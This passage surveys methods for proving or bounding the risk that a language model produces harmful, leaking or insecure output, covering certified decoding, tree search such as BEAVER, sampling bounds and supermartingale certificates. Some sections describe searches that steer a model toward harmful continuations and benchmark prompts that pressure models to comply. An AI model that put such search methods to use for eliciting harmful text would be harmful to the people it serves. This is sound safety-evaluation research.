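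When two tokens are possible, the certificate covers both. This produces a tree of all possible responses, and the certified result is the lowest score among them. The responses can differ, as long as all of them are good. Frequent branching makes the tree very large. In some experiments with more than 1,000 possible responses, Xiang and colleagues scored a random sample of 100, so those results are estimates, not guarantees.

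They tested two older 7-billion-parameter models, with one corrupted document out of ten. Secure decoding guaranteed a correct answer to 29 to 37 percent of short questions, while its accuracy without an attack was 53 to 62 percent. For short biographies, another language model graded the responses from 0 to 100. With a threshold of 4, the average guaranteed grades were 51.2 and 41.6 for the two models. Without an attack, secure decoding scored 63.4 and 62.4, and ordinary RAG scored 78.4 and 71.8. Secure decoding took 1.2 to 2.9 times as long as ordinary RAG, much less than ten times, because each run processes only one document.

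The certificate requires the clean documents and a reference answer, so a developer can compute it for test questions but not for a live query with unknown documents. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a provable defence for web search. *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) introduced another, and argues that existing defences are unreliable when the model knows little about the documents' subject.

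### Certificates that may be wrong

Certificates for large models often come from randomised smoothing, which runs the model on many randomly altered copies of an input and combines the answers. It treats the network as a black box, so it works on models of any size, but it usually certifies a single decision. For example, *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certifies a safety detector based on GPT-4o against changes to an average of about two tokens in a harmful prompt. The guarantee covers the detector's classification of the prompt but not the text a chatbot would write in reply.

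Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, call certification for generation "less developed" than for classification. They point out that generation is a sequence of classifications, so a classification certificate could in principle be applied at each step. But smoothing estimates probabilities from samples, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. The union bound limits the chance of any error to the sum of these chances. Wang and colleagues use 90 percent confidence for one classification, and at that level the bound reaches 100 percent at ten tokens and guarantees nothing. Using this bound to certify 1,000 tokens with 99 percent confidence would require an error probability of at most 0.00001 at each step.

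The actual error rate can also be higher than the stated one. Wang and colleagues studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. On a sentiment task, attacks found counterexamples to more than 30 percent of the certificates from two existing smoothing methods. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the changing choice of subnetworks. Their method, which also certifies that choice, reduced the rate to between 0 and 12 percent. Their explanation may be incomplete, since smoothing is valid for any fixed function of the input, including one that chooses between subnetworks. The methods also use samples to estimate a constant that should hold for every altered input, which could cause some of the violations. One invalid step is enough to invalidate the induction for a whole response.

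### Near-ties, sampling and sameness

A correct proof about exact logits may not hold for the program that generates the text. The result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of requests the hardware is processing. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits, which can change the chosen token when the top two are nearly tied. In bfloat16, logits of 20.05 and 20.00 round to the same number, so the decoder's tie-breaking rule picks the token. The rest of the response may then be completely different. If each computed logit can be off by up to r, the verifier should require a margin of more than 2r between the top two logits at every step.

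The certificate also stops applying if the system samples. A token that leads its only strong competitor by 0.5 in logits has a probability of 0.62 at temperature 1. If all 20 tokens of a response win by this margin, greedy decoding always produces the response, but sampling produces it less than once in 10,000 attempts. The other attempts pass through contexts that the verifier never checked, and some of the resulting responses may be harmful even if the greedy response is safe.

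Sampling is deterministic once the random numbers are fixed, so the induction can cover one set of random numbers at a time. A similar condition applies to Ghitu and Wicker's preference-trained models because they vote at temperatures of 0.15 and 0.25, and the count of altered votes is valid only if every model whose data is unchanged votes as before.

Proving that a response stays the same also doesn't show that it is acceptable. A model that answers every prompt in the region with the same dangerous instructions passes all T checks, and only the oracle can reject it. In some regions, the response should differ between prompts. If a region contains both "Transfer £100 to Anna" and "Transfer £1,000 to Anna", a certificate that the response stays the same proves that the agent gets at least one of them wrong.

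## Can searching the tree of possible responses bound their total risk?

When a system samples, a response can leave the greedy path at any token, so a bound on its risk must cover the other paths too. For a single fixed prompt, a verifier can do this without approximating the network, because each forward pass gives the next-token distribution exactly, up to rounding. The possible responses form a tree, and the verifier can explore the most probable part and treat the rest as unknown. Wadhwa and colleagues built their verifier, BEAVER, on this idea.

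### How BEAVER searches the tree

BEAVER stores the explored part of the tree in a token trie. Each node represents a prefix, meaning the first few tokens of a response, and each edge carries the probability of the next token. The probability of reaching a prefix is the product of the probabilities along the path to it. The frontier is the set of nodes where the explored paths currently stop. Some of these nodes are complete responses that the oracle has accepted or rejected. The rest are unresolved because either BEAVER has not yet extended the prefix or the oracle has not yet checked the response.

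The search starts from the empty response, which has probability 1. At each step, BEAVER takes the most probable unresolved node. If the node is a complete response, the oracle labels it without a forward pass. If it is an unfinished prefix, BEAVER runs the model once and adds a child node for every possible next token. The search stops when no unresolved node has a probability above a chosen tolerance ε, or when a budget of forward passes runs out.

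At any point, the frontier gives two bounds on P, the total probability of the responses that satisfy the oracle. The lower bound is the probability of everything the oracle has accepted. The upper bound is 1 minus the probability of everything it has rejected. The gap between them is the unresolved probability.

For example, a model's vocabulary might consist of a safe word, a banned word and an end token. The first token is the safe word with probability 0.7, the end token with probability 0.2 and the banned word with probability 0.1. After a safe word, the probabilities are 0.05 for another safe word, 0.9 for the end token and 0.05 for the banned word.

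| Forward passes | Accepted | Rejected | Unresolved | Bounds on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | [0, 1] |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | [0.2, 0.9] |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.135 | 0.035 | [0.83, 0.865] |
| 3 | 0.8615 | 0.13675 | 0.00175 | [0.8615, 0.86325] |

The second pass expands the safe word. Ending there has probability 0.7 · 0.9 = 0.63, which raises the lower bound from 0.2 to 0.83. The banned word has probability 0.7 · 0.05 = 0.035, which lowers the upper bound from 0.9 to 0.865. The last row assumes the same probabilities apply after a second safe word, which puts the sequence-level risk, 1 − P, between 0.13675 and 0.1385.

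In this example, the verifier rejects a response as soon as the banned word appears. This is valid for safety properties, but the oracle can check other requirements only on the complete response. Wadhwa and colleagues show the difference with a toy model that answers a harmless request with shell commands, some of which the oracle forbids. After eight forward passes, the bounds are [0.58, 0.91]. Rejecting forbidden commands immediately saves three of those passes and lowers the upper bound to 0.83.

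The bounds hold after every step, so a developer can stop the search at any time and still have a valid result. Each possible response is either already on the frontier or continues exactly one unresolved prefix. If generation always ends, the responses that continue a prefix have the same total probability as the prefix. Expanding a prefix therefore changes neither bound, while labelling a response tightens one.

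### What the search order guarantees

Wadhwa and colleagues prove that BEAVER, which expands the most probable prefix first, reaches a given tolerance ε in as few forward passes as any method that expands one prefix per pass. To reach that tolerance, a verifier must by definition expand every unfinished prefix with a probability above ε. A prefix is never more probable than any shorter prefix it extends, so BEAVER reaches all of these prefixes before any less probable ones and expands no others.

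If responses have at most L tokens, the search also needs fewer than L/ε passes. Prefixes of the same length are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and fewer than 1/ε of them can have a probability above ε. An unfinished prefix can have any of L lengths, from 0 to L − 1, so the limit for all lengths together is L/ε. For L = 32 and ε = 0.001, this is 32,000 passes.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that BEAVER gets the smallest gap for its effort, because the optimal order for reaching a tolerance may be a poor order for reducing the gap. Suppose prefix A has probability 0.5 and can continue in 1,000 equally likely ways, while prefix B has probability 0.4 and always ends at the next token. BEAVER expands A first, which resolves nothing immediately, whereas expanding B would resolve 0.4. This is hardly a flaw in the method, since a verifier can't know in advance which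 prefix will end soon.

### How much the search resolved in practice

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models on three tasks, with 300 prompts per task. In the privacy task, the model completes a list of names and email addresses, and the oracle rejects any response that contains one of 3,294 addresses from a public archive of company emails. In the secure-code task, the model continues a C or C++ program, and pattern-matching rules check for insecure code. In the toxicity task, the model finishes a sentence, and a classifier scores the text after every token. Each prompt also includes a system message that pressures the model to comply.

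In the privacy task, responses stop at 16 tokens, and BEAVER could run up to 500 forward passes per prompt with a tolerance of 0.01. In the other two tasks, responses stop at 32 tokens, and BEAVER could run up to 2,500 passes per prompt with a tolerance of 0.001. A prompt counts as risky if BEAVER proves that P is below 0.9, as safe if it proves that P is at least 0.9, and as open otherwise. The bounds in the table are averages over 300 prompts.

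| Model | Privacy: bounds on P | Toxicity: bounds on P | Toxicity: risky / safe / open | Secure code: risky / safe / open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | [0.513, 0.517] | [0.684, 0.908] | 54 / 142 / 104 | 103 / 54 / 143 |
| Gemma-3-12B | [0.527, 0.536] | [0.031, 0.317] | 281 / 1 / 18 | 117 / 59 / 124 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | [0.470, 0.513] | [0.004, 0.394] | 262 / 0 / 38 | 120 / 19 / 161 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | [0.466, 0.486] | [0.566, 0.786] | 93 / 74 / 133 | 97 / 57 / 146 |
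| Llama-3.3-70B | [0.510, 0.523] | [0.022, 0.237] | 279 / 1 / 20 | 155 / 25 / 120 |

The privacy bounds are tight, with an average gap of at most 0.043 after 15 to 26 forward passes per prompt. An email address is short, and the models put most of their probability on a few candidates. The toxicity responses are only twice as long, but the gaps are between 0.21 and 0.39. For Qwen3-4B, the average risk could be anywhere from 9.2 to 31.6 percent. BEAVER reached its tolerance and stopped on 295 of the 300 prompts and used up its budget on the other 5, so the budget was not the main reason for the wide gaps.

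Proving that a prompt is risky is much easier than proving it is safe. To show that the risk is above 10 percent, the search only has to find violations with a total probability above 0.1. To show that the risk is at most 10 percent, it has to find acceptable responses with a total probability of at least 0.9. For a target of one in a million, it would have to find acceptable responses that cover all but a millionth of the probability.

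These experiments could not have proved that the risk was that small, even with an unlimited budget. A modern vocabulary has about 150,000 tokens, so BEAVER keeps only the most probable tokens at each expansion, up to 99 percent of the probability or 500 tokens, and never resolves the rest. It also limits the size of the frontier. The discarded probability averaged 0.018 for toxicity and 0.024 for secure code, so the average upper bound on the risk can't fall below about 2 percent with these settings.

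The search needs only modest compute. In the 32-token tasks, each prompt took about two minutes. With 32 prompts running at once, a whole task took under 25 minutes on one GPU, or on two GPUs for the largest model. For toxicity, the classifier, rather than the language model, took most of the time.

The guarantee covers only one prompt, sampling at temperature 1, and the first 16 or 32 tokens, so a response that becomes toxic at token 33 counts as acceptable. For a region of inputs, each edge of the trie would have a range of probabilities instead of a single number. Rounding also matters. When Wadhwa and colleagues repeated some runs with a larger budget, the counts changed by up to two prompts per category, which they attribute partly to small differences in the probabilities that the model server returned.

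### Why a small tolerance can leave a large gap

The tolerance limits the probability of each unresolved node, but there can be many of them. Suppose the 20-token text from the earlier example, with two equally likely synonyms at every position, is a harmless refusal. After 10 tokens, there are 1,024 prefixes, each with a probability just below 0.001. With a tolerance of 0.001, BEAVER expands the 1,023 shorter prefixes and stops. The 1,024 unresolved prefixes together have a probability of 1, so the bounds are still [0, 1].

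BEAVER would need a tolerance below one in a million and just over a million forward passes to resolve this refusal completely. A 100-token refusal would require about 10^30 passes. These requirements are unrelated to danger, since every version of the refusal is acceptable.

The search may stop long before the responses end, even though the limit of L/ε passes grows only in proportion to length at a fixed tolerance. If the most probable next token always has a probability of 0.8, every prefix of 31 or more tokens has a probability below 0.001, and BEAVER never reaches a 32nd token. For responses of 200 tokens, it would accept nothing, and the upper bound on the risk would stay at 1.

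Wadhwa and colleagues measured the effect of the tolerance on Qwen3-4B, this time with a budget large enough for every prompt to reach it.

| Tolerance | Secure code: average gap | Secure code: passes per prompt | Toxicity: average gap | Toxicity: passes per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.393 | 219 | 0.268 | 82 |
| 0.001 | 0.247 | 1,161 | 0.224 | 561 |
| 0.0001 | 0.153 | 6,126 | 0.178 | 4,068 |

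Reducing the tolerance by a factor of 100 cut the toxicity gap by only a third and took 50 times as many forward passes. Each tenfold reduction multiplied the gap by about 0.8 and the number of passes by about 7. If this trend continued, reducing the gap to 0.01 would take another 13 tenfold reductions and more than 10^14 forward passes per prompt. This is a rough extrapolation from three points, but 32-token responses already seem to be near the longest the search can resolve for this task.

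An experiment with reasoning models shows the problem with real refusals. The reasoning is too long to search, so Wadhwa and colleagues sampled 50 reasoning chains for each of 10 prompts and used BEAVER to bound only the answer that follows each chain. In the toxicity task, 301 of the 500 chains from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking contained a decision to refuse. BEAVER proved that the answer was risky after 9 of these chains and safe after only 1. It could prove neither for the other 291, though most of those answers may well be harmless. Wadhwa and colleagues explain that a refusal can continue in many different phrasings, each with a probability below the tolerance.

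In the same experiment, reading the reasoning was not a reliable substitute for checking the answer. In the secure-code task, the model's draft code passed the oracle in 164 chains, but the final answer was provably risky after 80 of them. In the cases Wadhwa and colleagues inspected, the draft stopped before the insecure line, which appeared only in the answer, so these results don't necessarily show that the model switched from a secure plan to an insecure one.

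### Searching only for violations

A search meant to show that a model is unsafe can ignore acceptable responses. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) look for responses that violate a safety property and add up the probabilities of those they find. The total is a proven lower bound on the risk, since the true risk also includes any violations the search missed.

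The search uses the tested model's internal state to decide which prefixes to explore. For each prompt, an unrestricted model writes 64 harmful and 64 harmless responses. The average difference between the tested model's internal vectors for the two groups gives a direction associated with harmful text. The search then favours prefixes that are probable and close to this direction. It spends half of its budget expanding the tree and the other half extending promising prefixes with their most probable next tokens. If the direction is misleading, the search finds fewer violations, but the bound is still valid.

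Nazeri and colleagues tested this on four prompts that asked for harmful or restricted information, at several temperatures, with about 1,000 generated tokens per run. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no violations. Their search found some in almost every run, but the lower bounds ranged from 0 to about 1.3 in a million, and one was 3.6 × 10^-34. A bound that small shows that the decoder can produce a violation but gives little indication of whether anyone will ever see one.

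For one prompt given to Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 1, the proven lower bound on the risk was about 4 × 10^-7. The sampled responses gave an upper bound of 0.052 with 95 percent confidence. These bounds differ by a factor of about 120,000, so the true risk could be negligible or quite serious. More searching can raise the lower bound, but showing that the risk is acceptable requires an upper bound.

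Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own implementation of this method and compared it with BEAVER on two models, using 50 prompts per task and giving both methods the same budget per prompt. Their implementation proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER in all four comparisons, for example 20 against 47 for toxicity with Gemma-3-12B. The comparison probably favours BEAVER, because a prompt counts as risky only if its risk is above 10 percent, and violations that common are usually on probable paths. Nazeri and colleagues designed their search for much rarer events.

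### Cutting off the improbable branches

Other methods fix in advance how much of the tree to keep. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) introduced LLMCHECKER, a tool that keeps the most probable tokens at each step until their total probability reaches a threshold a, or until it has kept k tokens. All remaining tokens lead to a single terminal state. This produces a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and existing software can calculate exactly how likely the chain is to reach a given kind of text.

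The calculation is exact for the shortened tree but not for the language model. If each step keeps at least a fraction a of the probability, then L steps keep at least a^L. This floor falls quickly with length:

| Fraction kept per step, a | 32 tokens | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.034 | 0.000027 | 2 × 10^-46 |
| 0.99 | 0.725 | 0.366 | 0.000043 |
| 0.999 | 0.968 | 0.905 | 0.368 |
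| 0.9999 | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.905 |

The union bound also applies to the discarded probability, so losing no more than one in a million over 10,000 tokens again requires a limit of 10^-10 per step. Meeting that limit would mean keeping many more branches. Gross and colleagues found that the Gemma models needed about three tokens on average to reach 90 percent of the probability. Keeping three tokens at each of 100 steps gives about 5 × 10^47 paths, and if those tokens hold 90 percent of the probability at each step, the paths are guaranteed to hold only 0.000027 of the total.

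The floor is a worst case, and the search can keep much more probability than that. For example, if one token has a probability of 0.9999, a step with a threshold of only 0.9 still keeps all 0.9999. However, if the limit of k tokens takes effect first, a step may keep less than a, and the floor no longer applies.

The experiments with LLMCHECKER used continuations of 2 to 10 tokens and mostly kept 60 to 90 percent of the probability at each step. In one, Mistral-7B continued the phrase "The player won because" for five tokens. The tool built about 255,000 states in more than 13 hours and found a probability of 0.0365 that the text would lean towards male terms. The threshold was 0.8, so the floor on the total probability covered is 0.8^5, or 0.33. Even if the token limit never took effect, up to 0.67 of the probability may be missing, and the true value could be as high as 0.71. In another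 experiment, with a threshold of 0.6 and ten tokens, the floor is 0.006.

Spieker and colleagues report how much probability their search discards and use it to calculate an interval for the probability that a generated text has a given property. They remove a branch from the tree if its next token has a probability below 0.5 percent or if the probability of the whole path falls below 0.0001. The true probability of the property is at least its value in the shortened tree and at most that value plus the total discarded probability. For their manufacturing planner, which has four layers and a vocabulary of 53 tokens, the average probability of a valid plan is between 0.974 and 1 for the best-trained version and between 0.128 and 0.991 for the version with the least training data.

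Keeping less probable tokens helped only a little. Lowering the token threshold from 0.5 to 0.01 percent raised the best model's lower bound from about 0.975 to 0.981. The search still missed about 1.9 percent of the probability at even stricter settings, which Spieker and colleagues attribute to many valid plans that are each too improbable to keep.

The interval is especially important when the property is a violation. With at least 10 percent of the training data, no path in the shortened trees put the manufacturing steps in a forbidden order. Spieker and colleagues point out that this does not prove such plans are impossible. Shortening the trees discarded 2.6 percent of the probability for the best model, so the proven upper bound on its average risk of a forbidden order is 2.6 percent.

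*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) applies a shortened tree of the same kind to harmful requests. It keeps the original probabilities of the retained branches, so the total probability of the responses its evaluator judges harmful is a lower bound for the full model. On 100 requests, none of the models gave a harmful response under greedy decoding, but harmful continuations in the tree had a probability of 0.211 for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, compared with 0.004 for Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. A test of greedy outputs would therefore have rated these models the same, although harmful text was about 50 times as probable for Mistral as for the Qwen models in the explored part of the tree.

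### Sampling instead of searching

Sampling can give an upper bound without exploring the tree at all. A developer generates n complete responses to a prompt, counts the violations and calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for the probability behind a count. If there are no violations, the calculation is short. With a risk of q, the chance that all n responses are acceptable is (1 − q)^n. A one-sided bound with 95 percent confidence rules out every q for which this chance is below 5 percent, so

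risk ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For example, 3,000 acceptable responses give a bound of 0.001. Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which gives about 3.7/n.

The formula does not include the length of the responses. The tokens can depend on each other in any way, and the requirement need not be a safety property. The method also works with any decoding rule and with models that run behind an interface, whereas BEAVER needs access to the next-token probabilities. Longer responses only increase the computation needed to generate them. If 3,000 responses have 10,000 tokens each, the test takes 30 million forward passes, far more than the search used on any prompt but far fewer than it would need to resolve responses that long.

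A statistical test would take little compute at the 10 percent threshold used in the BEAVER experiments. If a prompt has almost no risk, 29 sampled responses, all acceptable, are enough to show with 95 percent confidence that the risk is below 10 percent, since 0.9^29 is about 0.047. At 32 tokens each, this takes at most 928 forward passes. On Qwen3-4B, BEAVER used an average of 560 passes per toxicity prompt and left 104 of the 300 prompts undecided. Some of these are probably close to the threshold and would need many more samples, but the test does not need more samples just because a safe answer can be phrased in many ways.

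Wadhwa and colleagues compare BEAVER with a sampling baseline that adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct responses it draws, rather than with this kind of test. The baseline's bounds are therefore proofs too, but drawing the same response again doesn't improve them, and every draw takes a forward pass for each token. BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many toxicity prompts risky and used 4.4 times fewer forward passes. For Gemma-3-12B, the baseline used about 2,170 passes per prompt and proved 52 of the 300 risky. That many passes is enough to sample at least 67 responses of up to 32 tokens. If 47 of 67 were toxic, a Clopper-Pearson interval would put the risk above 50 percent, far over the threshold.

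But at 95 percent confidence, the method may give an invalid bound up to one time in 20. A developer who tests 1,000 prompts separately should allow for up to 50 invalid bounds. To be 95 percent confident that all 1,000 are valid, the developer has to lower the error probability for each to 0.00005, which raises the bound from 3/n to about 9.9/n. The developer also has to fix n in advance, because sampling until the interval looks good enough makes the stated confidence too high.

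Bounding very low risks takes very large samples. A bound of one in a million requires about 3 million responses without a violation, or 30 billion forward passes if each response has 10,000 tokens. That is a lot of compute for one prompt and unrealistic for thousands.

The result for one prompt also doesn't bound the risk for a different wording. To cover more prompts, the developer can draw a new prompt at random from a distribution for each response. The bound then applies to the average risk over that distribution, which can be low even if one prompt is very dangerous. Suppose the distribution contains a million equally likely prompts and the model always violates the requirement on one of them. That prompt adds only one in a million to the average risk, but a user who knows it can cause a violation every time.

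Wadhwa and colleagues combine the two approaches by sampling the prompts and searching the responses. On the privacy task, BEAVER proved 145 of 300 randomly drawn prompts risky for Gemma-3-12B, which gives an interval of 42.6 to 54.1 percent for the share of prompts that BEAVER would prove risky. The lower end is also a valid lower bound on the share that truly are risky, but that share could exceed the upper end because BEAVER leaves some risky prompts unresolved. For Qwen3-4B on secure code, the interval is 29 to 40 percent, but 143 of the 300 prompts are unresolved, so the true share could be much higher.

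A developer could also use sampling to bound the risk from responses that a search leaves unresolved. If the search has rejected responses with a total probability v and left a probability g unresolved, the developer can sample n responses from the unresolved part, each time choosing an open prefix in proportion to its probability and letting the model finish it. If none of them is a violation, the total risk is at most v + 3g/n with 95 percent confidence. With g = 0.2, the factor g reduces the number of samples needed to a fifth, but a target of one in a million still requires 600,000 samples, even if v is zero.

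Tail-risk estimators try to reduce this number by making violations more common in the sample. As Nazeri and colleagues describe it, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell and colleagues, 2026) uses samples from deliberately unsafe versions of a model. The method relies on importance sampling, which weights each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. For instance, if half of the unsafe model's responses are violations, and the original model is a million times less likely to produce each of them, the estimated risk is 5 × 10^-7. This can take far fewer samples than waiting for the original model to fail. But if the unsafe model rarely produces some kind of violation that the original model does produce, the sample may miss it and the estimate may be much too low. According to Nazeri and colleagues,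 the method doesn't guarantee the accuracy of its estimates. However, adding up the original model's probability for each distinct violating response in the sample gives a valid lower bound on that model's risk.

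## Can a bound on future risk avoid the loss with length?

The union bound applies the same per-step limit to every acceptable context, so a single dangerous context can make the bound vacuous. A certificate instead gives each context its own number, based on how likely the response is to go wrong from there. If these numbers satisfy a simple condition at every step, the number at the prompt bounds the risk of the whole response, however long it is.

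### Future risk and certificates

The future risk h(c) of a context c is the probability that the response will end up in the bad set if the model continues from c. At the prompt, h is the sequence-level risk. For a safety property, h is 1 once the response contains a violation and 0 if it has ended without one. At every other context, h is the average of its values after the next token:

h(c) = sum of p(b | c) · h(cb) over all tokens b,

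where cb is the context c followed by b.

Working backwards from the finished responses would give h exactly, but there are far too many of them. Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025) point out in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* that even the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love" is intractable to compute, because it is a sum over all such texts.

A proof needs only an upper bound on h. A certificate is a function V of the context with three properties:

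1. V is never negative.
2. V is at least 1 at every violation.
3. At every acceptable, unfinished context the model can reach, V is at least as large as its own average after the next token.

The sequence-level risk is then at most V(prompt). To prove this, let the model generate a response and keep V fixed once the response ends or violates the requirement. By the third property, the expected value of V never rises from one step to the next, so after T tokens it is at most V(prompt). V is at least 1 for every response that has violated the requirement and at least 0 for all others, so its expected value is at least the probability of a violation within T tokens. This holds for every T, so the bound also covers responses of unlimited length.

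A supermartingale is a random process whose expected next value never exceeds its current value, and V is a supermartingale certificate. In *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025) build on this proof rule to certify more complicated requirements. They note that the exact risk always satisfies the rule, so an exact certificate exists in principle.

One of their examples is a gambler who wins £1 with probability 0.51 and loses £1 with probability 0.49 in each round, and who stops only when ruined. With x pounds left, V(x) = (49/51)^x is a certificate against ruin. It equals 1 at x = 0, and its average after the next round is

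0.51 · (49/51)^(x+1) + 0.49 · (49/51)^(x−1) = (49/51)^x.

A gambler who starts with £350 therefore has at most an 8.3 × 10^-7 risk of ruin, even if the game never ends. The union bound is useless here because a gambler with £1 left has a 0.49 risk of ruin in the next round.

If the third property fails by at most r at each step, the expected value of V can rise by r per token, and the bound becomes

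risk ≤ V(prompt) + Tr.

The union bound is a special case of this. Let V be 0 at every acceptable context and 1 at every violation. The average of V after the next token is then the per-step risk, so r = e and the bound is Te. A better V removes the dependence on length only if the condition holds without error. For a target of one in a million over 10,000 tokens, r must be below 10^-10, just as e had to be. Relative errors matter less. If the average of V can be up to 1.00001 times its current value at each step, the bound after 10,000 tokens is about 10 percent higher.

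### The two-branch example again

In the earlier example of a chatbot that usually refuses but answers "Sure" 1 percent of the time, the union bound was 2.55 and the true risk was about 0.0092. To build a certificate, let k be the number of tokens still to come. After "Sure", each token has a 0.05 risk of being the banned one, so we set V = 1 − 0.95^k. After a refusal, the risk per token is 10^-8, so we set V = k · 10^-8. Both choices satisfy the third property. For instance, after "Sure", the average of V at the next step is 0.05 + 0.95 · (1 − 0.95^(k−1)), which equals 1 − 0.95^k.

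At the prompt, V has to be at least the average over the possible first tokens:

V(prompt) = 10^-8 + 0.01 · (1 − 0.95^50) + 0.99 · 50 · 10^-8 ≈ 0.0092.

This is the true risk. Setting V = 1 for all compliant answers gives about 0.0100, the same value we found earlier by covering only the prompt and the refusals. V = 1 is always allowed, so a verifier can skip any group of contexts without loosening the bound much, provided the model rarely reaches them. Tree search gets its upper bounds the same way, by setting V = 1 at every unresolved prefix.

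### Probabilities known only within limits

We knew every probability in that example exactly. A verifier that covers many contexts at once gives only lower and upper limits on each probability, which lead to an interval Markov chain. *Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (2023) defines such a chain as having a finite set of states and an interval for each transition probability. An imaginary adversary may choose any probabilities within the intervals, as long as those leaving each state add up to 1.

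The support bot is a small example. Suppose again that the address begins with the employee's first name, which the bot often uses harmlessly. The chain has four states: ordinary text, a first name just written, a leak (the bot has continued from the name into the rest of the address), and the end of the response.

| From | To | Verified limits | Worst permitted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | First name | 0.005 to 0.02 | 0.02 |
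| Ordinary text | Ordinary text | 0.93 to 0.985 | 0.97 |
| Ordinary text | End | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.01 |
| First name | Leak | 0 to 0.001 | 0.001 |
| First name | Ordinary text | 0.9 to 1 | 0.999 |
| First name | End | 0 to 0.1 | 0 |

To bound the risk, we work backwards. With no tokens left, the risk is 1 in the leak state and 0 in the others. For each additional token, we find the permitted distribution that gives the highest average risk. We first give every transition its lower limit, then add the remaining probability to the most dangerous next state until it reaches its upper limit, then to the second most dangerous, and so on. From ordinary text, this gives 0.02 to the first name, 0.97 to more ordinary text and 0.01 to the end.

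Starting from ordinary text, the bound is 0.00017 for 10 tokens, 0.0012 for 100 and 0.0020 for 1,000, then stops growing. The worst choices form a permitted chain with exactly this risk, so no smaller bound follows from the limits alone. By comparison, the per-step bound of 0.001 allows a total risk of 0.99995 over 10,000 tokens. The version that uses the expected length still gives about 0.10, because the limits allow an average length of 102 tokens.

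For unlimited length, stopping the recursion after many steps doesn't give an upper bound, because its result approaches the limit from below. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) therefore updates both a lower and an upper value for each state. In the example, it is enough to round the values up to V = 0.002 for ordinary text and V = 0.003 after a first name. The worst-case averages at the next step are then 0.02 · 0.003 + 0.97 · 0.002 = 0.002 and 0.001 + 0.999 · 0.002 = 0.002998, respectively. Neither exceeds V, so V is a certificate and the risk is at most 0.002 for a response of any length.

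### What a verifier of single steps could contribute

The third property of a certificate concerns one context and one forward pass, which is what existing verifiers analyse. The average of V after the next token is a weighted sum of softmax probabilities, with the values of V as weights. If a verifier has bounded the logits over a whole group of contexts, the sorting method of Rezazadeh and Davoodi finds the exact maximum of this sum within those bounds. If the maximum is no larger than V for the group, the third property holds for every context in the group. If groups like this cover everything the model can write after any prompt in an input region, and V is at most δ at all those prompts, the sequence-level risk is at most δ for the whole region.

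*Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) takes a very similar approach to neural networks that control simulated machines. The networks sample one of two or three actions from a softmax. The method divides the possible physical states into regions, bounds the logits over each region and converts these bounds into an interval Markov decision process, which is an interval Markov chain with an additional choice at each state. The worst-case failure probability in this process is a proven upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps.

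The networks have two hidden layers of 32 or 64 units each, and Bacci and Parker could usually check at most 6 to 20 steps within three hours. The bounds depend heavily on how finely the method divides the states. In one task, the network must keep a ball bouncing for 20 steps. With eight-sided regions, the method proved that the probability of failure is zero. With rectangular regions, which it merged whenever one contained another, the bound for the same network was 0.63. Without merging, the bound fell to 0.006, but the model had 23,337 states and took 91 minutes instead of 30. For a car that follows another car for 7 steps, the bounds ranged from 0.62 to 0.031.

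However, *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) points out that dividing the states finely enough takes exponentially many verifier calls in the worst case.

### Certificates that are neural networks themselves

One can also train a second network to be V instead of building a chain. In *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022) train a certificate V together with a controller that has to reach a target without entering an unsafe region. Their V is at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − p) in the unsafe region. This is the same rule on a different scale, and it limits the probability of entering that region to 1 − p. V must also fall by at least a fixed amount on average at each step until the system reaches the target, which guarantees that the system doesn't wander forever.

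A verifier then lays a grid over the state space. At each relevant grid point, it checks that V falls by slightly more than necessary. The extra margin covers the points in between, because the networks' outputs can change only by a limited amount over a given distance. If a point fails the check, it is added to the training data and the process starts again.

Žikelić and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers of 128 units each and a time limit of three hours. They verified success probabilities of 93.3, 92.1 and 90.4 percent on three simulated tasks. The remaining risk of 7 to 10 percent is far above one in a million. In a second experiment, they started from briefly trained controllers. Training only the certificate failed on all three tasks, while also adjusting the controller succeeded on two, with verified probabilities of 96.7 and 80.9 percent. Some of the original controllers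 may have been unsafe, in which case no certificate could have existed. Still, the result suggests that a network trained without a certificate in mind, as today's language models are, may need changes before anyone can certify it.

Grids also become unmanageable as the number of variables grows. With 100 points per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and ten need 10^20. GPT-2 small represents each token in its context with 768 numbers. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) still describes an acute need for scalable methods, even for physical systems.

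### Why text is harder

A certificate for text has to hold for every context the model can reach. For a controller, a few numbers such as position and speed determine what happens next, however long the system has been running. A language model's next token can depend on everything in its context, so a small set of states has to group together contexts after which the model may behave very differently.

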